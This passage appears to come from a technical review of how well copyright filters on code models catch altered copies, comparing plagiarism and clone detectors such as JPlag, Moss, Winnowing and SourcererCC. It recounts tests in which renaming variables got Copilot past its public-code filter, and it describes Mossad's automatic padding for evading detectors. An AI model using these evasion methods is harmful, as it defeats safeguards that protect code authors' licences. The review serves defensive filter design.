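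Two later studies of MemFree found the same weakness in prose. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested it on news articles and books, and observed that it often led to misspellings and extra whitespace that did not reduce the risk of copying. They trained a model on news articles and compared nine set-ups, using eight measures of similarity. MemFree's output was less similar to the original than that of another randomly chosen set-up in 25% of comparisons. For the unprotected model, the figure was 20%.

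*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested MemFree on a model trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. MemFree cut the longest match with the true continuation from 542 characters to 73, but the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the real article rose only slightly, because most of the text was unchanged.

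Zhang and colleagues propose having a second model rewrite flagged passages until no long quotation remains, and refusing to answer if that fails. In their tests, this removed almost all quotations of more than 100 characters and changed more of the text than MemFree did. It would be a doubtful improvement for code, because rewriting a copied function to satisfy the filter could produce a Type 2 or Type 3 clone, and the programmer would be less likely to find out where the code came from.

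### Complaints from a programmer and a competitor

The best-known complaint about the filter came from Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who writes widely used software for sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros). In October 2022 he posted on Twitter that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code" without credit or a licence. He had set Copilot to block suggestions matching public code, but a short comment naming the operation he wanted still produced a function very close to his own for transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns).

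The news site DevClass reported that the suggestion also contained comments closely matching Davis's. The comments are stronger evidence of copying than the code itself, because there are only so many efficient ways to transpose a sparse matrix, but two programmers would rarely explain a step in nearly the same words. According to DevClass, another developer got similar results, so Copilot was not simply drawing on files on Davis's own computer.

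Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that, compared with Davis's example, the code was "similar, but different." He added that it was a tough problem and that "scalable solutions" were welcome. Both men could be right. If the suggestion was a near copy, a filter that looks for exact matches worked as designed, and Davis's code still reached other people without his name or licence. The licence, a version of the LGPL, also applies to modified copies, but Graveley's reply doesn't settle whether this suggestion was legally a copy.

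Six months later, Codeium, which sold a competing assistant, tested Copilot on another function from the same library. The function multiplies a sparse matrix by a list of numbers and adds the result to another list. Cognition's *GitHub Copilot Emits GPL. Codeium Does Not* (2023), a post written by Codeium, describes three tests. Copilot reproduced the function from its header with the filter off, but stopped after a couple of lines with the filter on. Codeium then declared the variables differently and renamed one, and Copilot supplied the rest of the function, including all of its logic, with the filter still on.

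Codeium had an interest in the outcome. It used the post to advertise its own product, which it says avoids the problem by leaving GPL code out of the training data, and it chose the function and the edits. Codeium also complained that the filter often suppressed harmless suggestions, but gave no count. The main result is still believable because it agrees with what Ippolito and colleagues found independently. It is also what we would expect from a strict rule, since the function has about 214 characters without whitespace and comments, and one well-placed change leaves no unchanged run of 150.

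### The age of the evidence

All of these tests took place between 2022 and April 2023, before GitHub announced its updated filter in August 2023. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how the current filters in Copilot or its competitors handle renamed or reformatted code. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, a 2024 paper, probed what seems to be an output filter on OpenAI's models and found that word-for-word copying triggered it, but the paper tested news and film text, not code. Gurioli and colleagues compare search methods on renamed code, but they use search systems they built themselves.

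The direct evidence on code also covers very few examples. Ippolito and colleagues tested two functions in altered styles and showed three near copies from unmodified prompts. Davis and Codeium add two functions from one library. Nobody counted how many altered copies the filter stopped, so this evidence gives no recall figure.

The results may no longer hold for Copilot. GitHub could have changed its filter, without saying so, to catch copies with changed names. It has also replaced the Codex model, so the mistakes and style changes that got past the filter in 2022 may be rarer or more common now. Anyone with a Copilot subscription could learn a lot by repeating the 2022 tests on a few hundred public functions.

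## Matching that tolerates new names and layout

Universities have been catching renamed copies for decades, because students who copy a program often rename its variables before handing it in. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, catalogued the disguises in a collection of copied Java programs, most of which volunteers had disguised. New formatting appeared 48 times, new names 44 times and new comments 30 times. None of these changes hid any copied code from JPlag, their detector.

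According to Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, a disguise still works against JPlag and similar tools only if it changes the representation that the detector compares. That representation contains no names, so renaming alone does not hide a copy.

### Comparing programs without their names

A detector of this kind works in three steps:

1. It splits each program into tokens and discards whitespace and comments.
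2. It replaces every name with the same placeholder, such as `V`.
3. It looks for runs of tokens that two programs share.

After the second step, the sample function looks like this (the line breaks are only for readability):

```text
def V ( V , V , V ) :
V = 0
V = 0
for V in V :
if V <= V <= V :
V += V
V += 1
return V / V if V else None
```

The Type 2 version gives the same sequence of 42 tokens, although a character comparison found no long run in common. The Type 1 version also matches.

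A single placeholder discards some information, since `total / count` and `count / total` both become `V / V`. A stricter scheme numbers the names in order of appearance, which turns the two divisions into `V5 / V6` and `V6 / V5`. Early versions of Moss, a detector that universities have used since 1997, did something similar. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken report in *Winnowing* (2003) that a single placeholder worked just as well when they also made the minimum match one unit longer, though they give no figures.

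A filter can also drop literals. This catches copies with altered constants but discards distinctive numbers such as the one in the Quake function, so a filter for code models should probably keep unusual literals.

By default, JPlag records assignments, method calls and the beginnings and ends of loops, branches and methods, but ignores the contents of expressions, including literals. A similar scheme for Python would reduce the sample function to 11 tokens: begin function, assign, assign, begin loop, begin if, assign, assign, end if, end loop, return, end function. The function below finds the last line that mentions a word and counts the mentions. It has nothing to do with averages, but it gives the same 11 tokens.

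```python
def last_mention(lines, word):
    latest = None
    mentions = 0
    for line in lines:
        if word in line:
            latest = line
            mentions += 1
    return latest, mentions
```

If the detector removes only the names, the longest run the two functions share is 10 tokens. JPlag can use its coarser tokens because it compares whole programs, and two students are unlikely to make the same structural choices for hundreds of lines. A code model's suggestion may be only eight lines long, so a chance match is more likely.

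A search tool that tolerates small edits may not tolerate renaming. AboutCode, an open-source project, is building a search tool for AI-generated code. The summary of a FOSDEM talk about the tool, *Supply chain security meets AI*, proposes fingerprints that stay similar when the code changes a little. But *Design for Modified Approximate Code search with Code Stemming*, also from AboutCode, acknowledges that in early tests the tool could miss a copy if all the variable names were different. To fix this, the developers plan to replace tokens with abstract values before fingerprinting, much as Moss does.

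### Winnowing

Moss has to find shared runs among many programs quickly. It could store a hash of every k-gram, but there are almost as many k-grams as tokens, so the index would be larger than the code. Keeping only every 50th hash would save space but fail as soon as someone added a token near the top of a file, because all the later positions would shift.

Winnowing, the algorithm that Moss uses, chooses hashes by their values instead of their positions. The operator sets two lengths: *k*, below which a match is too short to matter, and *t*, at which the algorithm must find every match. It then works as follows:

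1. Hash every k-gram in the program.
2. Slide a window of *w* = *t* − *k* + 1 consecutive hashes along the result.
3. In each window, keep the smallest hash (the rightmost one if there is a tie). The hashes kept are the program's fingerprints.

As an example, take the part of the sample function from `if` to `count += 1`. Without names it is 13 tokens long: `if V <= V <= V : V += V V += 1`. Let *k* be 4 and *t* be 6, so that *w* is 3. The 13 tokens contain ten 4-grams, to which we can assign made-up hashes:

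```text
if V <= V    61        V : V +=     47
V <= V <=    34        : V += V     12
<= V <= V    78        V += V V     83
V <= V :     25        += V V +=    56
<= V : V     90        V V += 1     39
```

The eight windows and their smallest hashes are:

```text
61 34 78  →  34        90 47 12  →  12
34 78 25  →  25        47 12 83  →  12
78 25 90  →  25        12 83 56  →  12
25 90 47  →  25        83 56 39  →  39
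```

The fingerprints are 34, 25, 12 and 39, so four hashes represent ten. Suppose another program shares only the six tokens `V <= V : V +=` with this one. Those tokens contain three 4-grams, with hashes 25, 90 and 47, which fill one window. Both programs keep 25 from that window, regardless of the code around it, so a lookup finds the match.

The same argument guarantees that the algorithm finds any shared run of at least *t* tokens. Such a run contains at least *w* k-grams, enough to fill a window, and the choice within a window depends only on its contents. The algorithm may or may not find a shorter run of at least *k* tokens. It ignores anything shorter than *k*, unless two different k-grams happen to have the same hash.

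The amount of storage is also predictable. Two neighbouring windows cover *w* + 1 hashes between them, and the later window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one of the two ends. For random hashes, this happens with probability 2/(*w* + 1). Schleimer and colleagues tested the prediction on 500,000 web pages with a window of 100. Winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or 1.99%, compared with a predicted 1.98%. An older method, which keeps hashes divisible by 50, stored about as many but left one stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprint, so it would have missed a copy of any passage within that stretch.

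Moss ranks pairs of programs by how many fingerprints they share and shows the largest matches to the instructor. Instructors can also supply code that everyone may use, such as an assignment template, and Moss ignores matches with it. A filter could ignore matches with the React start-up line in the same way.

Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean a match between two different passages that have the same hash. This definition leaves out similar code that was written independently. In trials they describe as informal, they found that setting *k* slightly too low produced "significant numbers of obvious false positives", but they don't give the value of *k*. According to *Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020), which presents a tool for getting copies past Moss by inserting statements, Moss doesn't disclose its settings to users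 either.

### JPlag and greedy string tiling

JPlag compares two programs directly, with a method called greedy string tiling:

1. Find the longest run of unmarked tokens that occurs in both programs.
2. Mark that run in both as a tile, so that no other match can use its tokens.
3. Repeat until no shared run of at least *M* unmarked tokens remains.

The default for *M*, the minimum match length, is 9. A lower value produces more accidental matches, while a higher one misses more copied passages. JPlag then calculates how much of the two programs, *A* and *B*, the tiles cover:

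similarity = 2 × tokens covered ÷ (length of *A* + length of *B*)

This formula works for comparing two complete homework programs, but it scores short copies too low to be useful in a filter. If a 42-token suggestion is a perfect copy of part of a 2,000-token file, the score is only 84 ÷ 2,042, or about 4%. Dividing the number of covered tokens by the length of the suggestion would work better for a filter, and gives 100% in this case.

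Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on four sets of real student programs, after looking for copies by hand. They flagged every pair with a similarity above 50%. On three of the sets, JPlag found all six copied pairs and raised no false alarms among 2,579 other pairs. The fourth set was much harder because its programs averaged only 43 lines and the task left little room for different solutions. There, JPlag found four of the six copied pairs and wrongly flagged seven of the other 1,764 (0.4%). Lowering the threshold to 30% caught all six but raised false alarms to about 80. Moss did worse on this set, finding one copied pair and raising roughly two dozen false alarms. The researchers doubted whether all six pairs were really copies, so these figures may somewhat understate both tools' accuracy.

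The short programs are the better guide to how a filter would perform, but the 0.4% false-match rate is per pair, so the risk of a false match grows with the number of programs the filter compares. Suppose a filter's index contains 1,000 independent solutions to the programmer's task, each with a 0.4% chance of a false match. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 98%. Most public files are unrelated to any given suggestion, but an index of public code could easily contain thousands of solutions to a common task.

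Sağlam and Schmid object to any fixed threshold because the similarity of unrelated programs varies too much between assignments for one threshold to suit them all. Universities can manage this because a person reads the most similar pairs and judges them. A filter that blocks suggestions has to act in a fraction of a second without human review, so it needs some kind of threshold.

### Finding the source of a renamed fragment

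Homework detectors search hundreds of programs, while a code model's training data may contain billions of files. Exact-match search already works at that scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows users of the OLMo language models which parts of a response occur word for word in the models' 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find the longest match for the text starting at some point in the response, it looks up where that text would belong in the list. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough. OLMoTrace does this for every position in the response, keeps the rarest matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. An average response of 458 tokens took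 4.46 seconds, which is fast enough for a curious user but more than 200 times as long as GitHub allowed for its filter.

Gurioli and colleagues tested how well this approach handles renaming. They cut fragments from known pieces of code, renamed some words, and used several methods to search 100,000 pieces of code for the source. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is its average score across searches. A search scores 1 if the true source comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on, or 0 if the source is missing.

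The researchers also built a hybrid that combines Winnowing with SourceTracker, a 300-million-parameter model that turns a piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers, called a vector. They trained SourceTracker so that a fragment's vector is close to that of its source, even after renaming. A vector database finds the 100 nearest candidates, and Winnowing then ranks them by how much their fingerprints overlap with the fragment's.

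| Fragment length (tokens) | OLMoTrace (all fragments put through renaming) | Winnowing (half put through renaming) | Hybrid (half put through renaming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 240 | 59.1% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

Exact matching does badly on longer fragments because every renamed word interrupts the match. This leaves only short pieces that each occur in many files, so the true source no longer stands out.

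Unlike the version in Moss, this version of Winnowing uses runs of five characters and, judging by the description, leaves the names in. It tolerates renaming because it counts the fingerprints two pieces of code share, wherever they occur, instead of requiring one long match. Without whitespace and comments, the sample function contains 119 overlapping five-character runs. Renaming `count` breaks up the long matches but leaves 85 of these runs intact, while the Type 2 version keeps only 10. Counting shared fingerprints therefore works well when only a few names have changed, but a detector has to drop the names to reliably catch copies in which all of them have.

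The experiment mostly tested light renaming. A word was eligible only if it had more than three letters and appeared more than twice in the fragment, and each eligible word had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random string. In the sample function, only `total` and `count` qualify, so the "renamed" version would have a 64% chance of being identical to the original. A seven-token fragment contains about two names on average and would rarely have an eligible word, which helps explain why OLMoTrace did best at that length. When the researchers raised the chance of replacement from 10% to 60%, still leaving short and infrequent names unchanged, average scores across all lengths fell by 4.5 percentage points for Winnowing and 4.0 for the hybrid.

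The comparison with OLMoTrace was also uneven, because all of its test fragments went through the renaming step, but only half of those used for the other two methods did. This can't explain the whole gap. At 60 tokens, even with a perfect score on unaltered fragments, OLMoTrace would have averaged only 72% on a half-and-half mix, still well below the other two methods.

OLMoTrace has another handicap that may matter more. It was designed for prose, so its matches can't continue past a full stop or a line break. A 60-token fragment of code averages more than six lines, so the tool would break up even a perfect copy. Barmina and colleagues dropped this rule from their own tracing tool to keep code in one piece. Gurioli and colleagues don't mention dropping it, and exact matching might have scored higher without it.

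The hybrid's score of 89.6% reflects how well it ranked the source of each fragment, and every fragment in the test had a source in the collection. A filter also has to recognise when there is no source, which this experiment did not test, so the score can't be read as the share of renamed copies a filter would catch. When the hybrid returned the wrong code for a 60-token fragment, a language model judge rated its similarity to the fragment at 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for true sources. Most of these wrong results would have been false alarms in a filter. The collection was also tiny compared with public GitHub, and a larger one would contain more lookalikes.

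### Search time

The search time of the researchers' version of Winnowing grew almost in proportion to *N*, the number of pieces of code in the collection. They fitted it with the formula 1.294 × 10⁻⁹ × *N*^1.0573. If the result is in seconds, as seems likely, searching a billion pieces would take about four seconds.

The hybrid avoids this because its vector database links each vector to others nearby, and a search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the closest match. Search time therefore grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. Gurioli and colleagues extrapolate that the first stage would still take milliseconds with 100 billion pieces of code. Ranking the 100 candidates adds about 0.3 milliseconds. But Winnowing can't recover a source that the first stage misses. Averaged over all fragment lengths, the true source was among the 100 candidates 79.4% of the time.

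The settings probably account for much of winnowing's slowness here. The researchers kept only 16 bits of each hash, which allows 65,536 different values. In a collection of a billion pieces of code, each value would point to at least 15,000 pieces on average, and the program would have to sort through those lists. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes of 50-character runs for their web pages, and in a sample of 20,000 pages, 82% of the fingerprints occurred only once.

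A filter that drops names and then looks up long runs of tokens could therefore be nearly as fast as an exact one. It would have to split each suggestion into tokens first, but that takes very little time. JPlag's tiling method, by contrast, has to compare the suggestion with each file in turn. In 2002 it needed about 0.4 milliseconds per pair of programs. Even on a machine 100 times as fast, a billion comparisons would take more than an hour, so tiling could only check a short list of candidates.

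### False alarms when names no longer count

The best evidence on accidental matches comes from *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010), which examined how much of a program someone could assemble from pieces of other people's code. Gabel and Su took about 6,000 open-source projects, totalling 420 million lines, and counted a token as redundant if it belonged to a run of tokens of a given length that also occurred elsewhere in the collection. They excluded duplicate files and files with the same name to focus on coincidences. They measured redundancy once with the original names and once with names replaced by numbers, which still had to match consistently. The table shows the redundant share of the median project.

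| Run length (tokens) | Java, original names | Java, numbered names | C, original names | C, numbered names | C++, original names | C++, numbered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 72.2% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 3.2% | 48.1% |
| 35 | 3.9% | 23.0% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 77 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 120 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A check that ignores names is useless for Java at 20 tokens, or about three lines, because it would match most of an ordinary program. At 35 tokens it would still match almost a quarter. At 77 tokens, ignoring names adds only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points to the match rate. But Copilot's overall match rate is under 1%, so a similar increase would more than double the number of matches.

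These figures are shares of tokens rather than suggestions, and some of the matches are real copies, so they are not false positive rates. Gabel and Su think most matches at the longest lengths are deliberate copies. The accidental share would probably be higher for a real filter, because GitHub's index is far larger than their collection and using a single placeholder for all names is looser than numbering them. Allowing for small edits would raise it further. With numbered names, allowing one mismatched token raises the Java figure at 35 tokens from 23.0% to 30.4%.

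No one appears to have published a measurement of how often a filter that ignores names would flag original suggestions from a code model. The closest study, cited by Gurioli and colleagues, examined the source links that Gemini and Bing Copilot attach to generated code. Up to 48% of Gemini's links were unrelated to the code. The study's researchers suspected that the links came from a search engine, so we can infer little about token matching from the figure.

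A filter could limit false alarms by running two checks, a short one with the original names and a longer one without them. In the Java projects, 35-token runs with original names matched 3.9% of the code, and 77-token runs with numbered names matched 4.9%, so the two checks would match similar amounts of code. The longer check would catch a renamed copy of a function of 11 lines or more. The sample function is shorter, so its Type 2 version would still get through.

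## Copies with inserted, reordered or refactored statements

A filter that drops names still needs a long unbroken run of matching tokens, and one added statement is enough to interrupt it. The Type 3 version of the sample function has the line `seen += 1` between the start of the loop and the `if`. Without names, that part of the two versions looks like this:

```text
original:  for V in V : if V <= V <= V :
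copy:      for V in V : V += 1 if V <= V <= V :
```

The copy contains none of the three 4-grams that cross the point in the original where the new line was inserted: `in V : if`, `V : if V` and `: if V <=`. Even a one-token insertion always breaks the *k* − 1 k-grams that span it by separating their tokens. The k-grams on either side are unchanged.

The whole Type 3 version, with its two added lines and rewritten ending, keeps 13 of the original's 33 ten-token runs. The longest run it shares with the original is 16 tokens, down from 42. Copies of longer functions are not much easier to catch. For example, a filter that removes names and looks for 77 matching tokens will miss a copy of a 300-token function with everything renamed and three evenly spaced statements added, because the additions split the original code into four runs of 75 tokens.

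Methods that add up shorter matches are less affected by insertions. Greedy string tiling with a minimum match of nine tokens would still match 29 of the original's 42 tokens, or 69%. Only frequent insertions would lower that share to the level of unrelated code.

Reordering has a similar but usually weaker effect. Swapping the lines that set `total` and `count` to 0 changes nothing once the names are removed, because the two lines become identical. Swapping the two lines inside the `if` cuts the longest shared run from 42 tokens to 30. Devore-McDonald and Berger tested reordering on Moss with 30 student programs. Moving whole functions usually left the score unchanged and never lowered it below 85%. Within a function, Moss failed to match one or two moved lines but consistently matched blocks of three or more.

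### Padding a copy automatically

Joy and Luck argue that disguising a copy takes a student as much work as doing the assignment, but they assume that the student makes the changes by hand. Devore-McDonald and Berger built Mossad to show that software could make them instead. Mossad inserts statements that have no effect on the result, compiles the program to confirm that its behaviour is unchanged, and stops once the detector's score falls below a target.

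They tested it on three C assignments from university courses: sorting strings, converting part of a colour image to greyscale, and writing a recursive function that counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Each assignment had 120 or 135 student solutions, none longer than 116 lines. They disguised five solutions to each assignment, with a target of 25%, and gave them to Moss with the others. Pairs that included a disguised program scored 15.4% on average, compared with 26.2% for pairs of legitimate programs.

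The 26.2% covers only the most similar pairs of students' programs, because Moss lists just the top 250 pairs for large classes, and 135 programs make 9,045 pairs. In the researchers' test of JPlag, which reports every pair, legitimate pairs averaged 28.2% overall but 76.9% in the top 250. The Moss result therefore shows that disguised copies do not stand out at the top of the list, where teachers look. It doesn't show that they resemble their sources less than unrelated programs resemble each other.

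For the JPlag test, Mossad used JPlag's own scores to disguise programs. Pairs that included a disguised program averaged 1.1%, and none scored above 38%. The maximum is the more useful figure because the average includes pairs of a disguised program and an unrelated one. Programs disguised for Moss also mostly evaded Sherlock, a detector by Joy and Luck. Pairs that included these programs averaged 6.2%, though one reached 61%, while legitimate pairs averaged 24.1%.

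The padding was also hard for people to notice. Thirty doctoral students training as teaching assistants each had 20 minutes to grade ten programs, some padded and some scrambled by a commercial-style obfuscator. They rated the padded programs about as highly as real student work for design and readability, and the scrambled ones far lower. However, they did not have the originals next to the copies, and nobody had asked them to look for plagiarism.

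Mossad makes random choices, so it can turn one program into many different copies. The researchers made 30 versions of each of five programs, and no two versions of the same program scored above 27% against each other. An operator therefore couldn't solve the problem by adding known disguised copies to a filter's index.

### Removing the padding

Devore-McDonald and Berger found one countermeasure themselves. They compiled all the programs and had Moss compare the resulting assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions), because an optimising compiler deletes statements that have no effect. This undid the padding in all three assignments. But compilers also add stock instructions to every function, which produces false matches, and many languages don't compile this way. A code model's suggestion would often fail to compile because it is only part of a program.

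Sağlam and Schmid tested two source-code defences as additions to JPlag. One, token sequence normalisation, runs before the comparison. It builds a graph of which statements depend on which, deletes those that nothing depends on, and writes out the rest in a standard order. In the Type 3 version of the sample function, the result does not depend on `seen`, so normalisation would delete both added lines. The first 34 tokens would then match the original again, and only the rewritten ending would differ.

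Subsequence match merging runs after the comparison and joins neighbouring matches separated by only a short gap. In the same example, it could join runs of 16, 5 and 13 tokens into one match covering the same 34 tokens of the original. It doesn't depend on whether the code in the gap does anything, so it can also help when the changes are not padding.

Sağlam and Schmid used student programs from six assignments, four in Java and two in C++. They disguised some with padding, some with automatic refactoring (restructuring that preserves behaviour) and some by asking GPT-4 to rewrite them. The table gives the median similarity between a disguised copy and its source, as a range across assignments. The medians for unrelated programs were 0% to 16% without a defence.

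| Defence added to JPlag | Padded, Java | Padded, C++ | Refactored, Java | Rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–20% | 19% | 14–35% | 20–67% |
| Token sequence normalisation | 97–100% | 39–43% | 13–34% | 15–69% |
| Subsequence match merging | 22–58% | 39–41% | 25–43% | 23–84% |
| Both | 97–100% | 74–75% | 25–41% | 19–83% |

Normalisation almost completely reversed the padding in Java but not in C++. This may be due to the kind of padding rather than the language, because Sağlam and Schmid padded the C++ programs with Mossad and the Java programs with another tool, PlagGen. Using both defences closed much of the gap.

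Normalisation did not help detect refactored copies, since they contain little dead code. Match merging widened the gap between the median copy and the median unrelated pair by up to 22 percentage points. For copies rewritten by GPT-4, the largest gain was 19 points, and on one C++ assignment merging gained less than one point. In more than 50 attempts, GPT-4 failed to produce a valid rewrite of three programs longer than 300 lines. A current model would have little trouble with programs of that length, so the last column probably overstates how recognisable a rewritten copy would be today.

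Merging raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by 0.8 to 6.6 points, while normalisation changed it by about one point at most. Sağlam and Schmid consider both effects negligible in practice, which is reasonable when a teacher reads the results.

They also ran Mossad against the improved detector on 20 C++ programs. To get below 25% similarity, it had to make the median program more than four times as long as the original, which would be easy to spot among other students' submissions. Without the defences, the median program was about twice as long as the original. The defences also raised the median time from 24 minutes to 110 on one assignment and from 48 to 190 on the other.

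### Reversing refactoring

*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a little refactoring can break a match. A short function prints square roots in a `for` loop. The altered version uses a `while` loop and moves an increment into the print statement. The two versions share no run of more than three JPlag-style tokens. JPlag's default minimum is nine, so their similarity would be 0%.

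The researchers' tool, Nocte, rewrites every program into a standard form before JPlag compares them. It turns each program into a graph that records its structure, the order in which its parts run and how data flows between them. It then applies 14 rules, repeating each one until it no longer applies. One rule changes every `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others replace a variable used only once with its value, or swap the branches of an `if` whose condition is negated. Nocte also removes dead code and puts independent statements in a fixed order, after which the two square-root functions are identical.

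On four sets of Java homework, Nocte separated the median refactored copy from the median unrelated pair by 76 to 92 percentage points. Match merging separated them by 23 to 39 points, and token sequence normalisation did no better than plain JPlag. The test was close to a best case for Nocte because it used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has rules to reverse, although the researchers had built the disguising tool separately. They acknowledge that an `if` can be rearranged in countless ways. In the sample function's Type 3 version, the new ending replaces a conditional expression with an early return, a change that matches none of the 14 rules.

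Nocte barely helped with programs that GPT-4 had rewritten. Some rewrites changed loops in ways that a new rule could cover, but others used a different algorithm or called library functions, and the researchers consider these outside Nocte's scope. Nocte also made unrelated programs look somewhat more alike on the two larger assignments, and it did so more than match merging.

### Clone detectors and BigCloneBench

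Unlike researchers who study plagiarism, those who study clones want to find copies that programmers made in the ordinary course of work. Maisch and colleagues point out that clone detectors therefore do not account for deliberate evasion. This is only a partial drawback for a filter, because most users who receive a copied suggestion aren't trying to hide anything.

SourcererCC (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) tolerates inserted and reordered statements by ignoring order. It treats each function as a bag of tokens, leaving out operators, and counts the tokens two bags share. In the main tests, two functions counted as clones if they shared at least 70% of the larger bag's tokens. The Type 3 version of the sample function shares 27 of its 33 tokens with the original, or 82%, so it counts as a clone.

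SourcererCC compares names as written, so the Type 2 version shares only 11 of 28 tokens (39%) with the original and falls below the 70% threshold for a match. A copy that contains every token of the original also falls below the threshold if added code makes it more than 43% longer.

The usual test for such tools is BigCloneBench, a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java functions from 25,000 open-source projects. It divides Type 3 clones by how similar they are once names and literals are removed, and groups the least similar with Type 4. The table compares SourcererCC with ECScan, a newer detector from *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025).

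| Clone category | Similarity without names | SourcererCC recall | ECScan recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Type 2 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Very strong Type 3 | 90–100% | 93% | 95% |
| Strong Type 3 | 70–90% | 61% | 66% |
| Moderate Type 3 | 50–70% | 5% | 8% |
| Weak Type 3 or Type 4 | Below 50% | 0% | 1% |

SourcererCC's 98% for Type 2 suggests that most real Type 2 clones keep many of their names, unlike the Type 2 clone of the sample function. For strong Type 3 clones, SourcererCC found 86% of pairs within one project but only 48% of pairs from different projects. Sajnani and colleagues think that names change more when copies move between projects. The cross-project figure is lower than the table suggests, and it matters most for a filter because a code model's output nearly always ends up in a different project from the source.

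Precision, the share of reported pairs that really are clones, was 91% for SourcererCC and 98% for ECScan. Each figure comes from a sample of about 400 pairs checked by hand. SourcererCC's false alarms were mostly functions that used the same library in similar ways, or unit tests that made similar checks on different behaviour.

ECScan first looks for functions that share a run of three lines after names are standardised. Requiring only one shared line raised recall for strong Type 3 clones from 66% to 74%, but precision fell from 98% to 69% and the search took 13 times as long. ECScan also discards any run of lines that occurs in more than 0.7% of functions.

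These recall figures vary with the set-up. A third detector, NiCad, found 95% of strong Type 3 clones in the 2015 comparison. The 2025 comparison also included NiCad, but no tool in it found more than 81%.

The bottom row of the table is very weak evidence because of how BigCloneBench was labelled. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) explains that people judged whether a single function performed a given task, such as copying a file, even as a minor part of what it did. They never judged pairs of functions; a program marked any two that shared a task as clones. For example, one function is labelled "copy file" because it uploads a file to a server, so it counts as a clone of every other function with that label.

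Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the weakest clone category in BigCloneBench, which makes up about 95% of the benchmark. They estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in that category do not have the same main function, so a detector that misses nearly all of them is usually right to do so. Of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench, they estimated that 128 contain results these wrong labels could affect, mostly on Type 4 clones.

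The criticism does not apply to Types 1 to 3, which require the code itself to be similar, but the moderate row is still somewhat suspect. ECScan's developers found that most pairs in the two lowest categories shared little except routine structure, such as error handling. The sample function's Type 3 version would fall into the moderate category because only seven of its twelve lines match, yet SourcererCC would catch it. The 5% recall for that category probably reflects the pairs in the benchmark more than how many lightly edited copies SourcererCC would miss.

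### Comparing code by its vectors

Another way to tolerate edits is to search by vectors, as the first stage of Gurioli and colleagues' hybrid does. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tried this on a dataset that Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues had published in 2018 to test detectors on code with changes throughout a file. On 900 pairs, half of them clones, the vectors separated the clones from the rest perfectly with a similarity threshold somewhere between 0.53 and 0.79. The results were much worse at 0.19, the best threshold for BigCloneBench. A filter's operator would have to choose a threshold without knowing which kind of code comes next.

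Results on a large codebase were also much weaker. In *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) searched a company's private code with vectors from several models. The best single model had a precision of 39.71%, so about three in five of the pairs it reported were not clones. Combining two models raised precision to 46.91%. Half of all pairs in the 2018 test were clones, but almost none are in a real codebase, so there are far more chances for a false match.

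### From a class of hundreds to billions of files

Any filter that indexes long token runs has the same weakness as k-grams. Token sequence normalisation and Nocte could also fit into a filter. Both process each program separately, so an operator could standardise public code once, before hashing it, and then standardise each suggestion as it arrives. On a laptop, Nocte processed 660,000 lines of the largest assignment in 9 minutes and 20 seconds, or about 1,200 lines per second. At that rate, an eight-line suggestion would take about 7 milliseconds, which is a large part of the 10 to 20 milliseconds GitHub allows for its search but not prohibitive.

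Match merging, like string tiling, could only check a short list of candidates, and the source of a heavily padded copy might not be on it. SourcererCC has an index, but it took four and a half days on one workstation to compare all the functions in a collection of only three million files (250 million lines), or about 80 milliseconds for each function of at least ten lines.

Suggestions are also incomplete. A teacher has the whole program and can tell that nothing uses `seen`. If a suggestion stops in the middle of a function, the next line might print `seen`, so a filter can't safely treat it as padding. The filter could ignore such variables anyway when looking for matches, but different functions might then look alike.

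Most of what deters students from padding copied code does not deter users of a code model. Padding makes homework conspicuously long, but a programmer who gets a padded function from a code model can delete the extra lines, and Copilot does not check edited code. Students also don't know what score will attract attention, whereas a user of a blocking filter can see whether the code was blocked. These differences concern people who want to get around the filter. Someone who receives a copy by accident is more likely to get one with a few changed statements than one with dozens of useless ones, and the defences handle a few changes much better.

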